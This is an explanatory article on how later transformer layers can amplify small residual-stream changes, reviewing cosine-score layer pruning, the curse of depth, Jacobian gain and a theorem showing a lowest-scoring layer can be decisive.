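# How later layers of a transformer can amplify a small change made by one layer

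## What a layer adds, and two meanings of "how much it matters"

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, from a dozen in small models to more than a hundred in the largest. For each token, the model keeps a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and every layer adds another vector to it. The running total is called the residual stream. At the first layer, it encodes little more than the token's identity, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic; by the last layer, it holds the model's prediction.

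The vector a layer adds is often short compared with the vector already in the residual stream. But every later layer computes from the altered stream, so a small change early on may cause large changes later. Many researchers have nonetheless taken a short vector as a sign that a layer is unimportant, and some have deleted layers from trained models on that basis.

### One layer, and the sum of all layers

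Most current models normalise the stream before each part of a layer, an arrangement known as pre-norm. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ works in two steps:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

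The residual stream entering layer $l$ is $h_l$. The attention part adds $a_l$, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then adds $m_l$, which it computes separately for each token's vector. The residual stream leaving the layer is $h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$, so the layer's contribution is $a_l + m_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$.

The usual form of normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. If the stream entering the layer doubles in length but keeps its direction, the attention part gets exactly the same input as before, and the MLP gets nearly the same input as long as the attention output is short compared with the stream. What a layer computes therefore depends far more on the stream's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026)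 notes. However, the layer's output is added to the stream at its full length. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that the same output can therefore change the direction of a short stream a lot and that of a long one very little, and that the layer has hardly any information about the stream's length.

After the last layer the model normalises the final state $h_L$ once more and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix $W$. The result, $\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W$, is a list of scores called logits, one per token in the vocabulary, and a standard function (the softmax) turns these into probabilities. Since every layer only adds, the final state is a sum:

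$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector with which the token starts. This is exact, as *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out, with the final normalisation applied to the sum as a whole. The logits themselves split into one share per layer only on a condition that McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, spell out: the divisor in the final normalisation has to stay at the value it took in the original run.

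Some newer models depart from the plain sum, which gives every earlier output a fixed weight of one. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that with the plain sum, the model "cannot directly choose which previous writes should be emphasized". A design called Attention Residuals instead uses learned weights that differ from token to token, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a language model with a version of it. In such a model, the weights alone can make an early contribution count for more or less in later layers. The definitions below are for the plain sum.

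### Two measures of size

The simplest measure of a contribution is its length as a share of the stream's length, $\lVert a_l + m_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert$.

The other common measure is the cosine score, which captures how far the layer turns the stream. The cosine similarity of two vectors $x$ and $y$ is $x \cdot y / (\lVert x \rVert \lVert y \rVert)$, which equals one when they point the same way and zero when they stand at right angles. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, define the score of a layer as

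$$\text{score}(l) = \text{average of } \left( 1 - \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l \rVert \, \lVert h_{l+1} \rVert} \right)$$

where the average runs over the tokens of each text and then over a set of sample texts. The reasoning behind it is that a layer whose output equals its input could go without any loss, so a layer that comes close to this should be nearly as dispensable. Pre-norm lends the score some further support, since later layers respond mainly to direction.

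The two measures can disagree, because a fairly long contribution can have a cosine score near zero. A contribution that points exactly along the stream scores zero however long it is. For a contribution at right angles to the stream, the score is roughly half the square of the relative length, so it falls quickly as the contribution gets shorter. A contribution half as long as the stream scores about 0.11, and one a tenth as long scores about 0.005.

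Both measures also depend on how long the stream has become. Adding a vector at right angles to the stream, or partly along it, makes the stream longer. Only contributions that point far enough against the stream shorten it, and Figliolia and Millidge argue that a long run of those is unlikely in a space with so many dimensions. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports a mean length of 9.26 at the start of the stack and 941.86 at the end. A late layer would have to produce a vector about a hundred times as long as an early one's to have the same relative length. Larger weights could produce such a vector, but Csordás and colleagues observe that most training discourages them through weight decay, a penalty on large weights. So late contributions are probably small partly because of the architecture and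 the training recipe, regardless of what those layers compute.

### A sum whose terms depend on each other

Removing one layer's term from the sum also changes the terms that later layers add, so the final state generally changes by something other than the removed term. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* works through the case of adding a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer. Each later layer then starts from a different input, to which both the MLP and the normalisation respond nonlinearly, and adds something different. The later state is therefore not the old state plus $v$.

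Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give this dependence a formula. Write $g_j(h)$ for the contribution that layer $j$ makes when its input is $h$. If an earlier layer $i$ has already added its own contribution, layer $j$ produces $g_j(h + g_i(h))$ instead. The difference

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

is the part of layer $j$'s contribution that exists only because layer $i$ came before it. Kim and Lim measured it for neighbouring layers in seven models of up to seven billion parameters, chosen because their developers had published snapshots from the course of training. At the earliest snapshots the difference was typically 0.30 to 0.43 times as long as the later layer's whole contribution, depending on the model. By the end of training the range was 0.52 to 0.80.

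Kim and Lim also checked that the difference affects the output. They subtracted it from the stream right after the later layer and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Subtracting the difference multiplied perplexity by between 2.3 and 218. Subtracting a random vector of the same length multiplied it by between 1.2 and 18.6, and in each model the increase was smaller. Dependence between layers is thus large in these models and grows with training. But their ratio compares the difference with the later layer's contribution, so it does not show whether the later layer amplified the change, that is, whether the difference is longer than the earlier contribution that caused it.

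### Direct, indirect and total effect

"How much a layer matters" can mean how far the layer moves the stream, which is the size of its contribution, or how far it moves the output. For the output, McGrath and colleagues borrow three definitions from causal inference. Let $c$ be a layer's contribution, $c'$ a replacement for it, and $M(c)$ everything that the later layers add when the contribution is $c$. Let $y$ be a logit, which depends on both $c$ and $M(c)$.

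- The total effect is $y(c', M(c')) - y(c, M(c))$. The experimenter alters the contribution and lets all later layers respond.
- The direct effect is $y(c', M(c)) - y(c, M(c))$. The contribution changes, but the later layers add what they added in the original run.
- The indirect effect is $y(c, M(c')) - y(c, M(c))$. The contribution stays, and the later layers add what they would have added to the altered stream.

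Removing a layer is the case where $c'$ is zero. Csordás and colleagues do this by setting $h_{l+1}$ equal to $h_l$ and running the rest of the model as usual, so the change they observe in the output is a total effect.

A toy example shows how much a layer's direct and total effects can differ. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that a single coordinate of the stream determines a logit and starts at zero. One layer adds 0.1 to the coordinate, and a later layer adds five times the coordinate's current value, or 0.5, so the final value is 0.6. Removing the earlier layer brings the final value to zero, a total effect of −0.6, of which −0.1 is direct and −0.5 is indirect. Now suppose that the earlier layer adds the same vector, but the later layer subtracts four fifths of the coordinate's value. The final value is then 0.02, and removing the earlier layer has a total effect of −0.02, the sum of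 a direct effect of −0.1 and an indirect effect of +0.08.

The two parts add up exactly to the total here because the final state is a sum. In a real model, they add up exactly only if the experimenter holds the divisor of the final normalisation constant.

Calculating a direct effect takes little compute, because with that divisor fixed one only has to multiply the contribution by the unembedding matrix. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method misses the indirect effect. To measure that, one has to intervene and run the later layers again. A contribution at an earlier token has no direct effect on the current prediction, since it can reach the current token only through attention in a later layer. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that direct accounting credits each piece of a logit to the last component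 that wrote it, not to the source of the information. In the first toy case, the later layer would get five sixths of the credit for a value that would have been zero without the earlier layer.

### Gain, absolute and relative

To follow a change through the layers one compares its size before and after. Let $\delta_l$ be a change in the stream at layer $l$ and $\delta_k$ the difference between the altered and the original stream at a later layer $k$. The absolute gain is $\lVert \delta_k \rVert / \lVert \delta_l \rVert$. The relative gain compares shares of the stream:

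$$\frac{\lVert \delta_k \rVert / \lVert h_k \rVert}{\lVert \delta_l \rVert / \lVert h_l \rVert}$$

Suppose a change has length 1 in a stream of length 100, and some layers later it has length 2 in a stream of length 400. The change has doubled, so the absolute gain is 2. Its share of the stream's length has fallen from 1 per cent to half a per cent, so the relative gain is 0.5. The same run could therefore be correctly reported as amplification using absolute gain or as damping using relative gain.

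For most purposes, the relative figure is closer to what the next layer works with, because normalisation divides the change and the stream by roughly the same factor. In the Llama model above, a change made at the bottom would have to grow about a hundredfold in length to stay the same size relative to the stream.

### The Jacobian

For very small changes there is a standard tool. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of derivatives $J_l = \partial h_{l+1} / \partial h_l$, which records how much each coordinate of the output moves when each coordinate of the input moves slightly. To first order,

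$$\delta_{l+1} \approx J_l \, \delta_l$$

Because the layer adds its contribution to its input, $J_l$ is the identity matrix plus a matrix $A_l$ that describes how the contribution responds to a small change in the input. The layer therefore passes on the change $\delta_l$ and adds $A_l \delta_l$ to it. The change gets longer if $A_l \delta_l$ points in the same direction as $\delta_l$ or at right angles to it, and gets shorter only if $A_l \delta_l$ points sufficiently against $\delta_l$.

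A change then passes through one layer after another, so the matrices multiply. A small change to layer $l$'s contribution first appears in $h_{l+1}$, and reaches the final state as

$$\delta_L \approx J_{L-1} J_{L-2} \cdots J_{l+1} \, \delta_{l+1}$$

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, compute such products for three trained models. Because gains compound, a change that grows by 10 per cent at each of thirty layers ends up about 17 times as long, and one that shrinks by 10 per cent at each layer ends up at about 4 per cent of its original length. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, therefore express growth as an average rate per layer, which is the logarithm of the gain divided by the number of layers.

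With two later layers, the product expands to $(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1$. The identity term $I$ is the direct path to the output, and every other term passes through at least one later layer. An ordinary derivative adds all these terms together, which is why *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) controls how gradients flow to isolate direct effects, some of which skip many layers.

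The full matrix is hard to work with because attention lets a change at one token affect all later tokens. *Chaos in reason* (2026) computes a separate Jacobian for each part of a layer and reduces each to one number, the sum of its squared entries divided by the number of dimensions. For a square matrix, this number is the average squared gain over all directions. The average can be one even if the matrix greatly stretches a few directions and flattens the rest.

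A Jacobian gives a good approximation only near the point where it is computed, as Ostrow and colleagues emphasise. Removing a whole layer is a finite change, even when the layer's cosine score is close to zero, so the product of Jacobians may predict its effect badly.

Researchers disagree about whether the size of a layer's contribution can stand in for its total effect. Size is easier to measure, since a single run of the model gives it for every layer, while total effects take a new run for each layer removed. Some researchers hold that size is a good enough guide to which layers a model can do without. Others hold that later layers can amplify a small contribution until it determines the output, which Hinostroza and colleagues call a snowball effect. Still others hold that later layers mostly damp what reaches them, or compensate for what is missing, so even a large contribution may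 have little effect on the output.

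## The view that a layer which changes little matters little

Those who treat the size of a layer's change as a good guide to its importance reason that a layer which barely changes its input should be nearly as dispensable as one that adds nothing. The cosine score rests on the same reasoning. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applies it to whole layers and to their attention and MLP parts. The paper describes the redundant ones as those that "produce outputs that are similar to their inputs" and the important ones as those that alter their inputs significantly.

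The idea predates today's large models. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) proposed dropping every layer whose input and output had a cosine similarity above a threshold. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) removed single layers from language models, repeating an experiment that Veit and colleagues had run on image networks in 2016. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other layer barely raised perplexity.

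### The argument from the sum

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, give the fullest statement of the reasoning. They begin with the final state as the sum of the starting vector $h_0$ and every layer's contribution. If there were many terms, and each layer computed its term from $h_0$ alone, losing one of them would hardly change the total. But each layer computes from what the earlier layers have left in the stream. If one removes layer $l-1$, layer $l$ receives $h_{l-1}$ instead of $h_l$. With $g_l(h)$ again standing for the contribution that layer $l$ makes when its input is $h$, the state after layer $l$ becomes

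$$h'_{l+1} = h_{l-1} + g_l(h_{l-1})$$

Gromov and colleagues call this a mismatch and expect it to be very damaging except when the stream changes slowly from layer to layer, so that $h_l = h_{l-1} + \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ short compared with the stream. Layer $l$ then receives nearly what it would have received anyway, and the state after it should be nearly the same as before. The same reasoning applies to a block of consecutive layers if the state after the block is close to the state before it.

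They also note that removing any layer has a cascading effect, because every later layer then works from an altered stream. They predict that removing early layers does more harm than removing deep ones, because early layers have more layers after them.

The argument depends on a premise that they do not state. Subtracting the altered state from the original one gives

$$h_{l+1} - h'_{l+1} = \varepsilon + g_l(h_{l-1} + \varepsilon) - g_l(h_{l-1}) \approx J_l\,\varepsilon$$

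This difference is small only if layer $l$ does not enlarge $\varepsilon$ much, and the difference at the output is small only if the later layers together do not enlarge it much either. Suppose the removed contribution was 5 per cent as long as the stream. The final state is off by 5 per cent if the difference keeps its share of the stream's length, but by nearly half if that share grows by 12 per cent at each of twenty later layers. The argument therefore holds only if the later gain is modest, and a low cosine score does not guarantee that, as Hinostroza and colleagues have since proved.

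Someone who holds this view can reply that experiments can test whether later layers greatly amplify small changes. If later layers did, removing low-scoring layers would wreck the model, and researchers have tried removing them many times.

### What happened when researchers removed layers

Gromov and colleagues studied seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. For each block of $n$ consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the stream entering the block and the stream leaving it, at the last token of each text. They removed the block with the smallest angle and connected the layers on either side. As an optional last step, they fine-tuned the model briefly on ordinary web text, which they called "healing".

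They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came with 45 to 55 per cent of layers removed for the Llama-2 models, about 35 per cent for Mistral 7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could thus lose up to roughly half of its 80 layers before its accuracy fell. Healing changes the weights of the remaining layers through fine-tuning, so an experiment with healing doesn't measure a total effect as defined above, where later layers respond with the weights they already have. However, healing made only a modest difference to these MMLU results.

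Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one. Without healing, this did far worse than choosing the block by its angle. In Llama-2-70B, accuracy fell quickly towards the level of random guessing. This is good evidence that the angle helps identify which layers a model can lose. After healing, though, the two methods performed about equally well.

In *ShortGPT*, Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a sample of books to score each layer separately by "Block Influence", their name for the cosine score. They then deleted the lowest-scoring layers. Removing 10 of the 40 layers of Llama-2-13B lowered its MMLU score from 55.0 to 52.2 (the paper's main results table gives 54.7), and the model kept about 92 per cent of its average score across thirteen benchmarks. Block Influence did better than the other measures they tested, though one based on the relative length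 of a layer's contribution came close.

He and colleagues computed the score for layers, attention parts and MLP parts on web text, programming instructions, mathematics problems and general instructions. The pattern was similar across these datasets. Deep layers scored low, apart from the last few, and attention parts scored lower than MLP parts. Attention parts also scored low throughout the training of MAP-Neo-7B, whose developers had published snapshots. These results show that the score is reproducible. They are weaker evidence that it measures importance, because anything that makes late contributions relatively small on all kinds of text would produce the same pattern.

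The removals by He and colleagues had more mixed results. Removing 32 of Llama-2-70B's 80 attention parts lowered its average score over eight benchmarks only from 73.9 to 73.8. But removing just 8 of its 80 whole layers lowered its MMLU score from 68.5 to 55.1, and removing 16 lowered it to 29.3, close to guessing. Gromov and colleagues had removed far more layers from the same model without such a loss. This may be because Gromov and colleagues measured the angle across the whole block of layers they removed, while He and colleagues scored each layer separately and removed the lowest-scoring ones. Sixteen layers that each turn the stream by 5 degrees each have a cosine score below 0.004, but if they all turn it the same way, together they turn it by 80 degrees.

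How little a removed layer seems to matter also depends on the test:

| Removal | MMLU before and after | Another measure before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Men and colleagues: 9 of 32 layers, Llama-2-7B | 45.4 → 44.0 | XSum (writing summaries): 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Men and colleagues: 9 of 32 layers, Llama-2-7B with compressed weights | 43.2 → 43.4 | Perplexity: 8.0 → 40.8 |
| He and colleagues: 8 of 40 layers, Llama-2-13B | 55.1 → 53.8 | BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text): 80.7 → 56.8 |

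In the second row, the exam score did not fall, while perplexity rose fivefold. Men and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate when a model writes a long answer. That would explain the first row but not the third, where the model only has to answer yes or no.

Gromov and colleagues report a similar split. Their pruned Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text) as soon as they removed any layers. Removing a few layers did not lower its accuracy on MMLU, even when it had to write out its reasoning first, so long answers alone do not seem to be the problem. They conclude that early layers probably store much of the knowledge and that deep layers do more complicated computation. This claim is narrower than saying that deep layers matter little. The pruning results support the view best when it is used to choose which layers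 to remove and when the model is tested on knowledge. They give less reason to think that a low-scoring layer has a small effect on everything the model does.

### Why late layers turn the stream less

Deep layers score low in large part because the stream grows. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the stream gets about 4.5 per cent longer at each layer on average, which amounts to a factor of about 8.3 over all 48 layers. A contribution of fixed length would therefore be 8.3 times smaller relative to the stream at the end of the stack than at the start. If the contribution is short and at right angles to the stream, its cosine score would be nearly 70 times smaller, because the score falls with the square of the relative length. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports faster growth in three other models, over the ranges of layers it analysed: about 8 per cent per layer in Gemma-2-2B, 11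 per cent in GPT-2 small and 33 per cent in Qwen3-8B-Base.

Men and colleagues derive the trend for a pre-norm model before training, when its weights are random. The expected squared length of the stream grows in proportion to the number of layers it has passed through, so its length grows with the square root of that number. Normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size, so all layers make contributions of roughly the same length. A contribution's length relative to the stream therefore falls in inverse proportion to the square root of depth, and the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output approaches one. They conclude that removing a deep layer may have a relatively small impact.

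Training changes this, because layers can learn to add longer vectors. By the triangle inequality, a layer that makes the stream 4.5 per cent longer must add a vector at least 4.5 per cent as long as the stream. Contributions of fixed length could not sustain that growth, since each would be a smaller share of the stream than the one before. In GPT-2 XL, the outputs of both the attention and MLP parts lengthen at about the same rate as the stream through much of the stack. Stream growth therefore raises the length a late contribution needs to change the stream's direction by a given amount, and trained layers vary in how far they meet that requirement.

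The last layer is the clearest exception to the trend. According to the derivation by Men and colleagues, it should be the most redundant layer, but removing it from Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Almost all of the damage came from losing the MLP part, since removing only that part raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only the attention part raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP works as part of the step that converts the stream into token scores. Gromov and colleagues found that blocks containing the last layer change the stream's direction about as much as any other block, so this exception does not count against the cosine score itself.

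### The curse of depth

In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that growth of the residual stream makes deep layers ineffective, and that this is a defect of pre-norm training. Their analysis is directly relevant to the premise missing from Gromov and colleagues' argument, because it concerns how strongly later layers respond to a change.

The mechanism is normalisation, which divides the stream by its size. A change of a given length therefore makes a smaller difference to the normalised input when the stream is long. Unless the layer's weights make up for this, its contribution hardly responds to the change, so the matrix $A_l$ shrinks and the Jacobian $J_l = I + A_l$ approaches the identity. Such a layer passes a change on with its length nearly the same, which means an absolute gain of about one. If the stream keeps growing, the layer's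 relative gain is below one.

Sun and colleagues assume that the states and the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Under that assumption, they show that the variance of the stream's entries, written $\sigma_l^2$ at layer $l$, grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. They then bound the norm of the Jacobian of the whole stack by

$$\prod_{l} \left( 1 + \frac{c_1}{\sigma_l} + \frac{c_2}{\sigma_l^2} \right)$$

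where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach one so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit however many layers there are. With linear growth the bound keeps rising.

If this describes trained models, later layers amplify a change only modestly, as the view requires, at least when the change is made late. The support is weaker for early changes, where $\sigma_l$ is small and the factors can be well above one. The fixed limit could also be large. Training fits a network's weights to the states they act on, so the two are not independent.

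As direct evidence, Sun and colleagues plot the Jacobians of Llama-2-7B, in which the off-diagonal entries nearly vanish in deeper layers. But they averaged the matrices over tokens, so entries that are positive for some tokens and negative for others would cancel. A Jacobian near the identity also does not mean that a layer does nothing, because a layer that adds the same large vector to every input has a Jacobian exactly equal to the identity.

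Their removal experiments are more persuasive. They removed one layer at a time from DeepSeek-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-13B, without fine-tuning. For many layers beyond the 18th, this lowered the MMLU score only slightly. In BERT-Large, an older model that normalises the stream after each part of a layer (post-norm), the deep layers were the important ones. Since BERT differs from the others in many ways, they also trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where they placed the normalisation. The layers that changed the stream's direction little and mattered little were the early ones in the post-norm model and the deep ones in the pre-norm model. Moving the normalisation therefore shifted both the small contributions and the small effects to different layers, which is better evidence for a link between them than a correlation within one model.

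Sun and colleagues propose a remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. In the 130-million-parameter model, this cut the variance at the last layer from about 175 to 25. With the scaling, removing deep layers did more damage, and perplexity in a one-billion-parameter model fell from 17.02 to 15.71.

Later papers agree more on the problem than on how to fix it. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) repeats the claim that deep layers come to behave like "costly identity mappings", and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) links several forms of sparsity to slower variance growth and better use of layers. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that LayerNorm Scaling did not discernibly improve the use of later layers and seemed to concentrate computation in earlier ones. *SiameseNorm* (2026)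 tried to flatten the growth another way, by starting with a much larger stream, of size about 45 instead of 2, but perplexity got worse by 0.4. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-norm models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, while models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. So growth of the stream does not stop additional layers from being useful, at least up to a depth well beyond that of most current models.

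The pattern also appears in protein models. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, studied 26 of them from seven families. They skipped a layer at some positions in a sequence and measured how much later layers changed at other positions. Skipping late layers usually had weak effects, and the late layers also had very similar representations. In most families the pattern became clearer in larger models. The effects of skipping late layers are probably weak partly because fewer layers follow in which an effect could show up. In the ESM3 family, however, the layers with the weakest effects were mostly the earliest ones.

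### Similarity as a working tool

Researchers still use the similarity of neighbouring layers to decide which layers do little. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) divide a model's middle layers into "active" and "idle" ones. They class as idle those near the output end whose cosine similarity to their neighbours exceeds 95 per cent, and infer that such layers add little new information. But at 95 per cent similarity, a layer can still add a vector about a third as long as the residual stream, if that vector is at right angles to the stream.

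*Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of models that reconstruct scenes from images, describes cosine similarity as a common guide to pruning, but also cites Hinostroza and colleagues' finding that it correlates weakly with the actual damage. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies cosine similarity to five image models. According to *PCC* (2026), cosine distance and the perplexity after removal are two widely used measures of a layer's importance. Methods based on cosine distance usually remove consecutive layers, while those based on perplexity remove layers scattered through the stack.

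Much of the appeal of similarity is that it is easy to compute. A single pass over some unlabelled text scores every layer and also gives the angle across every possible block of consecutive layers, of which an 80-layer model has 3,240. Measuring the total effect of every possible removal would take far too many runs, because there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 layers out of 40. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, published in a journal in 2026, He and colleagues also point out that the score needs only a layer's own input and output, so one can move the other layers out of memory while computing it.

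Kim and Lim found that, in all seven models they tested, neighbouring layers with more similar representations tended to depend on each other less. This fits the view that a layer that changes little also has little influence on the next, but the correlation between similarity and dependence ranged from −0.66 in one model to −0.19 in another. They conclude that similarity is a useful but incomplete signal, and that neither high similarity nor weak dependence between neighbours guarantees that a layer is safe to remove.

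## The view that later layers make small changes decisive

A layer's small contribution can decide the model's answer if later layers enlarge it enough. Hinostroza and colleagues argue for this view in their ICLR 2026 paper. They prove that a transformer can depend entirely on the layer with the lowest cosine score. They also removed layers one at a time from three trained models and found that the score poorly predicted the damage.

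### The theorem

Write $f$ for a transformer with $L$ layers and $f_{-l}$ for the same transformer without layer $l$. Take any set of distinct texts $s_i$, each with a correct label $y_i$ from a fixed list of classes, and any small number $\varepsilon > 0$. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that some transformer with $L \geq 3$ has a layer $l$, neither the first nor the last, for which

$$\text{score}(l) = \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(j) > \varepsilon \ \text{ for every other layer } j,$$

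$$f(s_i) = y_i \quad \text{and} \quad f_{-l}(s_i) \neq y_i \ \text{ for every text } s_i.$$

So layer $l$ has the lowest score of any layer, and that score can be arbitrarily close to zero. Yet removing layer $l$ takes the transformer from labeling every text correctly to labeling every text wrongly.

The transformer is built to suit texts chosen beforehand, so the theorem shows that such a transformer is possible, but not how often training produces one.

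### The proof in numbers

The proof starts with a simple case in which every text has the same correct label, class 0. The stream has three coordinates. The first is the logit for class 0, the second is the logit for class 1, and the third has no effect on the answer. Attention adds nothing, so each layer is just its MLP. Every token starts with the vector $(0, \delta, 0)$, where $\delta$ is a positive number. Without any layers, the model would therefore answer class 1, which is wrong. It has three layers:

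1. The first layer adds a large number $M$ to the third coordinate.
2. The second layer adds $\delta$ to the first coordinate.
3. The third layer adds $M$ times the first coordinate to the first coordinate, and subtracts $M$ from the third.

With $\delta = 1$ and $M = 100$, the stream develops as follows:

| | Full model | Cosine score of the layer | Without the second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
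| After the first layer | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After the second layer | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | |
| After the third layer | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | class 0 (right) | | class 1 (wrong) |

The second layer adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 100. The third layer increases that 1 to 101 while the stream's length stays at about 100, so the absolute and relative gains are both about 100. Removing the second layer lowers the logit for class 0 by 101, of which 1 is the direct effect and 100 is the indirect effect. The direct effect alone would not change the answer, because the final state would be (100, 1, 0) if the third layer still added what it added in the original run.

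Without the first layer, by contrast, the stream ends at (101, 1, −100) and the answer is the same. Yet the first layer's cosine score is nearly 20,000 times the second layer's.

To get a score of exactly $\varepsilon$, one adjusts $M$. The second layer's score is

$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\delta^2 + M^2}}{\sqrt{2\delta^2 + M^2}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{2M^2}$$

when $M$ is much larger than $\delta$. A score of one in a million, for example, needs an $M$ of about 707 if $\delta$ is 1. Meanwhile the other two scores approach one as $M$ grows. Hinostroza and colleagues add that the large number need not sit in a single coordinate. In a stream with 4,000 coordinates that do not affect the answer, adding about 1.6 to each would have the same effect as adding 100 to one.

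Each MLP in the proof has the form $\text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the third layer, $W_2$ has $M$ in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and this one weight does all the amplifying. The proof as Hinostroza and colleagues print it has two small slips, both easy to repair. They set $W_2$ to the identity matrix in the first two layers, which would add a copy of the layer's whole input to the stream along with the intended vector. Setting $W_2$ to zero leaves only the constant $b_2$, which is all that these layers need. The formula for the third layer's score is also slightly off. It should be

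$$1 - \frac{\delta(M+2)}{\sqrt{2\delta^2 + M^2}\,\sqrt{(M+1)^2 + 1}}$$

where the printed version has $M+1$ in the numerator and $\sqrt{1 + M^2}$ in the denominator. With the numbers above, the two versions agree to five decimal places, and both approach one as $M$ grows.

### Texts with different labels

The full theorem allows any labels, so the transformer has to tell the texts apart. Hinostroza and colleagues treat each text as a single token and put its label into the token's starting vector. With $C$ classes, the stream has $2C + 1$ coordinates: $C$ for the logits, one for the large number, and $C$ for the label.

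With two classes, a text labelled 0 starts at (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The first layer changes this to (0, 0, 100, 1, 0), and the second copies the label into the right logit, giving (1, 0, 100, 1, 0). The third layer raises that logit to 100, resets the third entry to 0, and adds 1 to the logit of the wrong class, so the stream ends at (100, 1, 0, 1, 0). The added 1 changes the prediction only if the second layer is removed, because the stream then ends at (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the wrong class has the larger logit. A text labelled 1 goes through the same steps with the two classes exchanged.

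If the number of classes is odd, the printed rule for choosing a wrong class picks the correct class for the middle label, so the pruned transformer would still classify texts with that label correctly. Hinostroza and colleagues point this out and note that assigning the labels differently fixes it.

The result is a lookup table, since each token already contains its answer and attention plays no part. It is very unlike a language model, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a layer with a near-zero cosine score must be dispensable.

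### Normalisation

Normalisation rescales the stream that the third layer works from, but in the simple case this need not undo the trick. Hinostroza and colleagues assume that normalisation takes place after each layer has added its contribution. In the simple case every token has the same vector at that point, so the learned constants of the normalisation can exactly reverse its effect.

The example also works with pre-norm. With RMSNorm, the third layer's MLP receives (1, 1, 100) divided by about 57.7, so its first coordinate is 0.017 instead of 1. To add 100 to the stream, the MLP needs a weight of about 5,770 instead of 100. Without the second layer, the first coordinate is zero both before and after the division, so the third layer again adds nothing and the answer is wrong.

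However, training seems unlikely to produce a weight as large as 5,770, especially with weight decay. If trained models amplify small changes this much, they more likely do it over many layers, since the gains of successive layers multiply.

### Two conditions

Hinostroza and colleagues identify two conditions that make the construction work. One is the snowball effect, in which a layer makes a subtle change and later layers amplify it. The other is that some dimensions of the stream don't affect the answer, so other layers can make large changes in those dimensions. This raises those layers' cosine scores without making the layers more useful.

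They expect both conditions to arise naturally in trained models, particularly on a single task, because much of what a model computes is irrelevant to any one task. The second condition is easy to accept, since a model that answers a yes/no question probably also represents much about the text that has no bearing on the question. The snowball effect is less certain, because it depends on how strongly the later layers respond to small changes. The theorem also does not strictly need the snowball effect, since the second layer in the simple case could decide the answer directly by adding 2 instead of 1.

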